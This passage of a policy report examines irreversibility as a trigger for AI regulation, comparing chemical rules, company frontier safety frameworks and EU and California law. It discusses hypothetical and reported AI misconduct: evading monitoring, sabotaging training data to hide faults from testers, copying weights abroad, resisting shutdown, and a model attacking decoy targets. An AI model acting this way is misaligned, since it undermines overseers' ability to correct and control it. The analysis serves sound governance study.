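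Sunstein also objects that irreversibility matters little unless the harm is severe. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for a special principle. If the possible loss in the example were 12 instead of 120, installing the agent irreversibly would be worth 17.8, about twice as much as waiting. On this view, irreversibility only makes a serious harm more serious, and the principle becomes part of a broader one about significant or catastrophic harm. Sunstein had proposed a separate principle for catastrophes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

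This objection is correct, so an outcome criterion in AI rules needs a minimum size of harm as well as a limit on the time and cost of restoration. Otherwise, it would classify an agent that permanently deletes a lunch menu as dangerous. But irreversibility can still be worth measuring separately, even if it only amplifies harm. In the worked example, it accounts for 12 units, more than a year's benefit from the agent.

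Flexibility isn't always good, however. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company that expects to earn billions from a release may judge the evidence badly when the release date comes, and might do better to bind itself beforehand. This is a reason to use fixed triggers, even though they remove an option.

### What chemical regulators measure

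International environmental law adopted the idea of treating irreversible harm as a distinct danger in 1992. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* reproduces, says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle gives no test for irreversibility and no deadline for restoring anything. Because it says "or", it also covers irreversible damage that isn't serious.

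The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, went much further. It has a special category, vPvB, for substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative, even if nobody has shown that they are toxic. Annex XIII, *Criteria for the identification of persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances* (2011), defines both terms numerically. A substance is very persistent if its half-life, the time in which half of it breaks down, is more than 60 days in water or more than 180 days in soil or sediment. It is very bioaccumulative if its concentration in aquatic animals can reach more than 5,000 times that in the water around them.

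Half-life is a good measure of reversibility because it determines both how much of a substance builds up and how slowly it goes away. Suppose a factory leaks one kilogram a day into a lake. With a half-life of 5 days, the amount in the lake levels off at about 7 kilograms, and half of that is gone 5 days after the leak stops. With a half-life of 180 days, it levels off at about 260 kilograms, and half of that remains six months after the leak stops.

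The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives this kind of reason for the rule in its *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2017), which explains that the long-term effects of accumulation are unpredictable and that ending emissions will not necessarily lower the concentration. Nobody can reliably set a safe level for such a substance, so the usual method of comparing exposure with a safe dose fails. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses nearly the same reasoning for veterinary medicines.

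One feature of REACH that is especially relevant to AI is what happens when the evidence is unclear. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must generally check it against the criteria. If the result is inconclusive, ECHA expects the company to produce more data until the answer is clear or, under certain conditions of use, to treat the substance as if it had failed. A company whose substance fails must minimise emissions throughout the substance's life.

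REACH also sets a stricter standard for exceptions. For many dangerous substances that need special permission, a company can get it by showing that it adequately controls the risk. Article 60, *Granting of authorisations* (2016), doesn't allow this for vPvB substances. The applicant must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk. REACH thus uses a physical measurement to decide whether a substance belongs in the category, and a broader judgement to decide whether anyone may use it. The measurement also involves judgement, since Annex XIII requires experts to weigh all the available evidence.

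Chemical regulation also shows that a measurable criterion doesn't make a regulator fast, which matters for AI because a model can spread across the world in a day. PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in products from raincoats to firefighting foam, have been in industrial production since the 1940s, but the EU is only now preparing a general restriction based on their persistence. The definition behind it covers more than 10,000 substances, according to the National Law Review, though its sponsors left out a few subgroups that degrade fully. The formal evaluation took almost five and a half years, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, and ended when an ECHA committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the law should follow in early 2027. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS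 ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that EU law suits PFAS poorly and that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce the chemical restrictions already in force.

### What could play the part of half-life for AI?

An AI equivalent of a chemical's half-life would have to measure how hard something is to undo, be available before widespread use, and not depend on proof of harm. No quantity meets all three requirements as neatly as half-life does, but there are a few candidates.

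The closest parallel is the persistence of copies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and withdrawing the download link doesn't remove those copies, just as closing a factory doesn't remove PFAS from a river. A regulator could ask what fraction of all copies the developer could disable within, say, 30 days. That fraction may be close to 100 percent for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, and it is close to zero for a published one. The measure is simple and available in advance, but it would also catch every harmless published model. REACH limits a similar problem by requiring bioaccumulation as well as persistence, and an AI rule would also need a second condition, perhaps a capability threshold.

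Another candidate is restoration time, which already helps to define irreversible harm. A regulator could estimate in advance how long it would take to undo the worst thing a system has permission to do. Restoration time is closer to what people care about than the persistence of copies is, but a hospital can change it in an afternoon by buying or unplugging a backup drive.

A chemical's half-life also depends on its surroundings, so REACH names standard environments, such as fresh water and soil, and sets a limit for each. An AI regulator could similarly define a few standard deployments, such as an agent with deletion rights in a medium-sized hospital, and require a restoration time for each. However, a hospital manager may well give the agent new permissions after the test, and nothing comparable happens to a chemical in water.

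A third measure, recovery from dependence, would be the time people need to resume a task at its former quality after they turn a system off. It would cover losses from using AI for too long, even if the AI never destroys anything.

### AI safety as control of irreversibility

Shu and Wei (2026) argue in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* that AI safety should centre on making sure no AI system can release irreversible power on its own, much as nuclear command systems try to prevent any single failure from launching a missile. They reason that nobody can prove an advanced AI system will always act correctly, so safety should not depend on such a proof.

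Their model gives every decision-maker, human or artificial, a "control mass":

control mass = λ × ι × ρ × φ

- λ is how many decisions it makes in a given time.
- ι is the average impact of a decision.
- ρ is the reach of a decision, for example the number of places where it takes effect.
- φ is the share of its decisions that can take effect without anyone outside having a real chance to reverse them.

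Whoever has the largest control mass is effectively in charge. Shu and Wei propose three boundaries to keep a human institution in that position. AI systems may not have final authority over irreversible decisions, may not directly control critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, and may not expand their own powers faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval.

One of their supporting results is that if each action independently has a small probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the hospital agent deletes 1,000 files a night, and each deletion has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something irreplaceable. Over a year, the chance of at least one such loss is about 31 percent. A system can therefore pass a strict test on each action and still be dangerous because it acts often.

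The main theorem, that the greatest control mass stays with people if all three boundaries hold, is much weaker. An agent that only sorts incoming messages, 10,000 a day across eleven hospitals, each with an impact of 1, has a control mass of 110,000 if nobody reviews its work. A hospital board that makes one decision a day with an impact of 1,000 across the same hospitals has a control mass of 11,000. By this measure, the message sorter has ten times as much control over the hospitals as the board, even though it crosses none of the boundaries.

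The proof avoids this result by considering only the decisions that matter for sovereignty, but the boundaries already reserve those decisions for people, so the conclusion is nearly the same as the assumption. The limit on self-expansion also has a gap, because it restricts how fast a system's powers may grow but not how far, and slow growth will eventually pass any ceiling.

Shu and Wei present no data, and they name the lack of empirical calibration as their most important limitation. They define an irreversible decision as one with a "large expected cost of reversal", without saying how large. Their examples include the use of military force, binding legal judgments and the release of self-spreading code. The boundaries are sensible advice about which decisions to keep from an AI system, and a company could adopt them without accepting the theorem. A regulator couldn't use them as a trigger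 until somebody set the limits on time and cost.

### Losing control a little at a time

Irreversible harm can come from a single event, such as the deletion of an archive, but some researchers worry more about losses that build up over time. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risk, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure software and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

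In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process they called gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI system seeking power. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to object.

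Shu and Wei are most persuasive when they describe how the process might look inside an organisation. A company first automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then gives the system more tools and lets it handle exceptions. Each step saves money and seems reasonable. Meanwhile, the company cuts staff and redesigns its other software around the AI, so going back becomes more expensive every year.

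A rule that examines each step separately would miss this. Suppose a regulator counts a change as irreversible if undoing it would cost more than $1 million. The hospitals hand over one more task to AI agents every year, and each handover adds $150,000 to the cost of returning to human staff. No single step comes near the limit, but after seven years the total is $1.05 million. The regulator would catch this only by measuring from a fixed starting point, such as the last year the hospitals could manage without AI.

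A capability threshold has a similar weakness, because it applies to one model at a time. The hospitals' agents may be seven cheap models from seven companies, none of them able to do anything alarming. A law that required permission for each new model would not address their combined effect, just as a limit on each factory's leak would not protect a lake with a hundred factories on its shore.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is still mostly conceptual. Nobody has measured a society's loss of influence to AI and shown that the society could not regain it. People can also depend on a technology without being harmed by it. Most people could not easily go back to life without electricity, and few regard this as a catastrophe. An outcome criterion for slow loss therefore has to identify what people must remain able to do, such as dismiss the people who run a hospital or overrule its software,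 rather than just count how much work machines do.

Shu and Wei suggest tracking how often humans override AI decisions, but a falling rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. Hospitals would learn more from practice runs in which they turned all their agents off for one weekend a year and recorded how long staff took to restore normal service. If that time rose from four hours in the first year to nine in the second and three days in the fifth, the trend would be clear. If hospitals were required to retrain staff once recovery took a day, they would do so while somebody still remembered how to do the work.

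## What do AI companies' safety policies count as dangerous?

Several AI companies mention irreversibility in their safety policies, but they seldom make it the condition that obliges them to act. A company usually starts by choosing which kinds of risk to watch, based on possible outcomes such as how many people might die and whether anyone could repair the damage. It then sets triggers for action on those risks, and most of these triggers are capability thresholds.

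The company uses the filter to decide which kinds of harm get triggers, then tests new models against those triggers. A kind of harm that fails the filter gets no trigger, so a model could become very good at causing it without the company being required to act.

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI published the wording discussed below in 2025 and may have changed it since.

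### OpenAI's filter

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for the most severe risks. OpenAI tracks a risk under it only if the risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can describe a causal path from an AI capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
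- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its list of criteria. The last criterion covers harms that are sudden or irremediable, so a sudden harm meets it even if people can repair the damage. A cyberattack that stopped card payments for a week and cost $300 billion would qualify, even though every shop would be open again the following week. OpenAI also doesn't say how long a remedy may take or how much it may cost, so careful people could disagree about whether a harm is irremediable.

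The criterion mostly excludes risks that develop slowly and can be repaired for a while. For example, a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems would take years, and for most of that time people could still do something about it. A criterion meant to catch irreversible harm can therefore miss harm that gradually becomes irreversible.

The requirement that a risk be measurable also excludes a lot. OpenAI studies some risks as research categories but doesn't yet treat them as tracked risks. One is "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources. OpenAI made it a research category because the company's account of how the harm would happen was not mature enough. Shutdown resistance therefore has no threshold of its own in the framework, and OpenAI's listed response is to turn the category into a tracked one.

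The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a similar change in October 2024. Anthropic had originally used autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, didn't justify them. It replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. By April 2025, both companies had demoted the capability threshold closest to loss of control.

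### OpenAI's triggers, and what happened when a model crossed one

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

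OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. At Critical, the safeguards must cover development as well, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. The requirements at this stage don't depend on whether the harm is reversible, so a model that could help kill thousands of people and one that could cause enormous but repairable financial damage would face the same halt at Critical.

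OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is partly defined by outcomes. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is being a superhuman research agent. The second, which it calls a lagging indicator, is producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, with a speed-up that is sustainable for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can likewise be met when AI progress runs at double its previous pace and automation is plausibly responsible. It is easier to see that the pace of progress has doubled than to agree on what "superhuman" means. But a company that waited for OpenAI's lagging indicator might already have had months of very fast progress before it had to stop.

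OpenAI first put its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to real use in August 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a longer hold on the largest planned run, prompted partly by the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

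The episode makes it clear that "Critical" means OpenAI must add stronger safeguards, not that a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI decides when the safeguards are strong enough. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, so in practice the halt applied only to activities that lacked them.

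*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Astra is mixed evidence for this. OpenAI delayed its work and now runs monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the activity being monitored, which a company would be unlikely to do for a rule it considered empty. However, the break-in also gave OpenAI a reason to take these steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the threshold.

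OpenAI applied the strictest rule to Astra because of its capabilities, but defended releasing it partly by pointing to its propensities, meaning how it tended to behave. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether they would attack those instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

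OpenAI now wants a broader approach than its current framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that sets safeguards by estimated capability has this weakness, because a company that underestimates a dangerous model will also fail to apply the safeguards it needs.

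OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December, but the direction is fairly clear. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. If the new framework follows this pattern, reaching a new stage could itself require OpenAI to argue that the work is safe, even if the model had crossed no capability threshold.

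### Persuasion, out in 2025 and back in 2026

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of risk. A model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria.

The last two criteria are the most likely obstacles. Propaganda is much older than AI, and it usually works slowly enough for other people to answer it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but he didn't accept that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

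OpenAI's position is reasonable for ordinary persuasion, such as a model that writes slightly better campaign leaflets, but much weaker for the old Critical threshold, which covered a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a model would be new, and it could do great harm in an afternoon by persuading the right engineer at a power station. By applying the filter to persuasion as a whole, OpenAI excluded this extreme case along with the ordinary one. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

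OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its policies in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework also covers loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) said its older framework was still the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's policy covers manipulation again, but without a working threshold for action. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing beforehand. The policy does set tiers for loss of control. At the middle tier, a model can evade monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and can insert flaws into software that survive expert review. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has reduced the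 risk.

The two documents also set very different figures for severe harm:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 dead |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
| Link to the harm | A plausible path from a frontier capability to the harm | The model "materially" contributes to a single incident |

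If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the older document's threshold is about 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money. An attack on hospital software that killed 300 patients and cost $4 billion would be a severe harm under the newer document but fall well short of the older one's threshold.

The newer definition also has no requirement like "instantaneous or irremediable". A loss of $1 billion counts even if insurers and engineers put everything right within a month. To meet the law, OpenAI therefore also assesses much smaller harms, whether or not anyone can undo them, while the older framework keeps its own criteria. OpenAI uses both sets of figures to decide which risks to assess, so it doesn't have to wait for 51 deaths before it acts.

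### Meta's "uniquely enable"

Meta called its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 "outcomes-led". The company started from a short list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with modest skills, and worked backwards to the scenarios that could produce them. Like OpenAI, Meta considered only outcomes that would be instantaneous or irremediable.

Meta then asked what a given model would add. If the model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would stop development. If the model gave significant help but was not enough to carry out a scenario, Meta would not release it. Meta has to make these judgments from the model's abilities, before anyone is hurt, so its policy ends up using something close to a capability threshold even though it starts from outcomes.

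The word "uniquely" is useful because withholding a model achieves little if a textbook would help an attacker just as much. But read literally, it weakens the standard with every release if each company compares its model with the latest one released. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and one releases its model in March. By June, the other company's model no longer enables anything uniquely, although it would give attackers a second and perhaps cheaper source.

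A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with weapons to the help they could get from tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. A model then counts as dangerous even if many similar models are already on the market. But a company may withhold help that anyone can already get elsewhere.

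### Anthropic's sabotage row

Anthropic's policy lists four dangers in a table. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The entry on misaligned systems is the clearest example in the five companies' rules of defining danger by irreversibility.

The row in Anthropic's table applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal their actions. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the chance of a global catastrophe later. Anthropic labels the column "capability or usage threshold", and this row depends on both capability and usage. A model that falls outside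 the row as a public chatbot could therefore meet its conditions once a company lets it help train its successor.

The outcome in the row is also unusual because it is a lasting rise in the probability of a catastrophe, which may come years later or never. Suppose an AI agent that writes training code at an AI company alters some data so that the next model will hide its faults from safety testers. Nobody is hurt that day, but the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. If an engineer finds the change within a week, the company can discard the data and retrain the model, which brings the chance back to 1 percent. If nobody finds it, the faulty model may help train its successor, and the chance stays at 3 percent.

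Anthropic notes in brackets that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, because a software company keeps copies of nearly everything and can usually undo whatever it knows about. The remark replaces the question of how much time and money restoration would take with an easier one, whether anyone would notice the sabotage.

A company can investigate the easier question by planting sabotage in its own code and counting how many attempts its reviewers catch. Suppose they miss one attempt in a hundred, independently. A model that tried fifty times would have a 39 percent chance of getting at least one past them. The reviewers would also expect to catch about 49 of the attempts, and after catching the first they would presumably start looking for others.

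The word "generally" matters because noticing a change doesn't always make it reversible. If a model copies its own weights to a server abroad, the company might notice within a minute and still never get them back. Likewise, everyone at the hospitals would notice a missing imaging archive on the first morning, even if no one could recover it. Conversely, an unnoticed change may disappear when engineers retrain a model from clean data. Noticing is therefore a reasonable substitute for reversibility inside a company with good backups, but a poor one almost anywhere else. Anthropic expects that the row may later apply to AI systems in government, where some decisions can't be reversed.

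If a system falls within the row, Anthropic plans to describe its abilities, its propensities and the monitoring around it in the risk report it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. For both, it concludes that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment considered is likely to be mitigated, though it treats one form of deliberate underperformance separately.

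The recommendation for the whole industry is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument might draw on limits to what the systems can access, tests showing that they can't commit irreversible sabotage, monitoring, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee that it will.

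### From commitments to recommendations

Anthropic became more reluctant to make guarantees in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, it committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

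Its reason is that if one company pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument is sound for a single company, but if every developer relied on it, none would pause.

Anthropic's answer includes commitments that depend on its competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. The policy requires no delay in a race among several close competitors with uneven safeguards,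 which is probably the most likely situation.

OpenAI proposed shared limits for frontier developers in November, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a looser provision that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A company can still do more than its policy requires. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The policy permits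 such a pause even when none of the commitments about competitors applies. But a voluntary pause is hard for outsiders to predict, and the next chief executive may be less willing to order one.

### Google DeepMind's levels and xAI's dishonesty rate

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses human control of AI through two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight. At the lower level, the model is aware and stealthy enough that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company plans to respond by automatically monitoring the model's reasoning. At the higher level, the company cannot rule this out even with such monitoring, and in 2025 it was still researching how to respond.

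The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU's chemicals rules do when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI used this standard when it tightened security around Astra on 7 August, more than three weeks before it was sure. Whether a developer can rule anything out depends on how good its tests are, which is a problem for all these thresholds.

The higher level depends on the monitor as well as the model. If Google DeepMind built a better monitor, a model could drop below the level without changing. If a model learned to reason without writing anything down, it could reach the level without becoming better at hacking or planning. This is sensible, because control is a relation between people and a system, but it means that nobody can determine whether a model has reached the level by testing the model alone.

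xAI chose a number. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, its criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. The testers first find out what a model believes by asking neutral questions. They then put it in a situation that rewards saying something else, for example by having it write publicity for a company with an embarrassing secret, and count how often it contradicts its own belief.

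This is a limit on propensity, which is rare among company triggers, and anyone with access to the model can check it. But it is so generous that a model could lie in 499 of 1,000 such situations and still pass. Honesty is connected to control, since people who supervise an AI system rely partly on what it reports, but the connection is loose. The hospital agent could report every deletion truthfully, including the one that destroyed the archive, and a dishonest model with no access to anything important could hardly escape anyone's control.

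| Policy | What triggers action | Where irreversibility or control enters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | In the filter, as "instantaneous or irremediable"; resisting shutdown is only a research category | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
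| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Risk tiers, mostly written as capabilities; none yet settled for manipulation | Loss of control is a risk category with exploratory tiers | No deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, or help significantly with one | In the filter, as "instantaneous or irremediable" | Stop development if Meta can't mitigate the risk; no release if the model only helps significantly |
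| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | Capability or usage thresholds, including heavy reliance and extensive access | In the sabotage row, as "irreversibly" higher odds of catastrophe | Risk reports and planned safeguards; delay only in stated situations involving competitors |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Capability levels, including two for instrumental reasoning | The company cannot rule out that a model undermines human control | Automated monitoring at the lower level; research into safeguards for the higher one |
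| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | For loss of control, a dishonesty rate of one in two or more on MASK | Dishonesty stands in for loss of control | The model fails xAI's criterion for deployment |

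## What do laws and proposed laws count as dangerous?

A law has to specify which developers it covers and when a government may intervene, so lawmakers can't leave the definition of danger entirely to companies. Most AI safety laws and bills take a similar approach. They select developers by training compute, define danger by deaths and financial damage, and require the developers to test for capabilities that could cause either. European law also mentions irreversibility, but only as a secondary consideration. The main American laws and bills leave it out of their definitions and list escape from human control as one of several ways a model might cause mass harm.

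### The EU's presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI. A general-purpose model falls under the stricter rules for "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The legal test is therefore a capability threshold, with training compute as a convenient way to apply it. The developer of a model above the compute threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

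The definition compares each model with the best ones available, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that matched the frontier in 2024 no longer does, even if the hospitals it could attack are no better defended. The 10²⁵ compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so an old model can still be above it after it no longer meets the definition.

EU law also defines systemic risk partly by its effects. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely. But it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a small, cheap model that erases a hospital's scans because somebody gave it too much access doesn't qualify, regardless of how much damage it does. If EU law covers such a system before it causes harm, it does so through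 the rules on uses.

### Where European law mentions irreversibility

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI that carry extra duties, such as screening job applicants or assessing asylum claims. Article 7 gives the European Commission eleven factors to consider before adding to this list. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Another is whether a human can override the system.

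Under the reversibility factor, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. For example, an AI system might wrongly cut off a family's housing benefit, and the office might restore the money four days later. If the decision infringed a fundamental right, the Commission must still treat it as hard to reverse. Officials therefore don't have to argue over how long a delay or how large a loss is too much. But the Commission may only add uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, so the factor gives the same result for almost every candidate and is nearly useless for telling them apart.

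Irreversibility has a more definite effect in Article 3, which defines the "serious incidents" that companies must report. An incident counts if it causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both "serious and irreversible".

This criterion is based on outcomes, but it is hard to apply as written. Suppose the hospital agent deletes the imaging archive, which closes the operating theatres for nine days. When the theatres reopen, the disruption is over, but the scans are still missing. If "irreversible" describes the disruption itself, only a hospital that never recovers would qualify, whereas the missing scans might be enough if it describes the consequences. The Act sets no time or cost limit that would settle this.

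The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Developers who sign it promise to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach (including a model copying its own weights to the outside) within five days, and a death within ten. Two days is the shortest of these deadlines, and it leaves little time to find out whether a disruption is irreversible. A developer that waits to be sure may miss the deadline. Because the report is an early warning, it is better to file it immediately, even though the disruption will sometimes turn out to be temporary.

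The code also lists difficulty of reversal among the marks of a systemic risk, meaning changes that persist and that people can fix only with extraordinary effort or resources, or not at all. This is close to a practical definition of irreversibility, though without figures. But difficulty of reversal is only a "contributing" characteristic, like speed and a tendency to set off further risks. Developers use these characteristics to decide whether a risk outside the code's standard list deserves attention. The standard list has four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

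After identifying the risks, a developer must set tiers, defined by capabilities, that determine whether each risk is acceptable. It may also define the tiers by propensities or risk estimates. This resembles OpenAI's framework, which uses irreversibility to help choose the risks and capability to determine when the company must act. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk-modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are.

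The Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. The Act's outright bans instead cover practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and apply regardless of how much computation it took to train the system.

### California's shutdown duty and its successor

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under their control. The bill identified covered models by compute and cost, with a separate test for companies that spent more than $10 million adapting an existing model.

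Inspectors can check compliance with a shutdown duty by running a drill before anything goes wrong. However, the duty in SB 1047 covered only the copies a developer controlled, so a company that had published its model's weights could pass the drill while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model would operate in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe harms, some of them potentially irreversible.

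That report influenced the state's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

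- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

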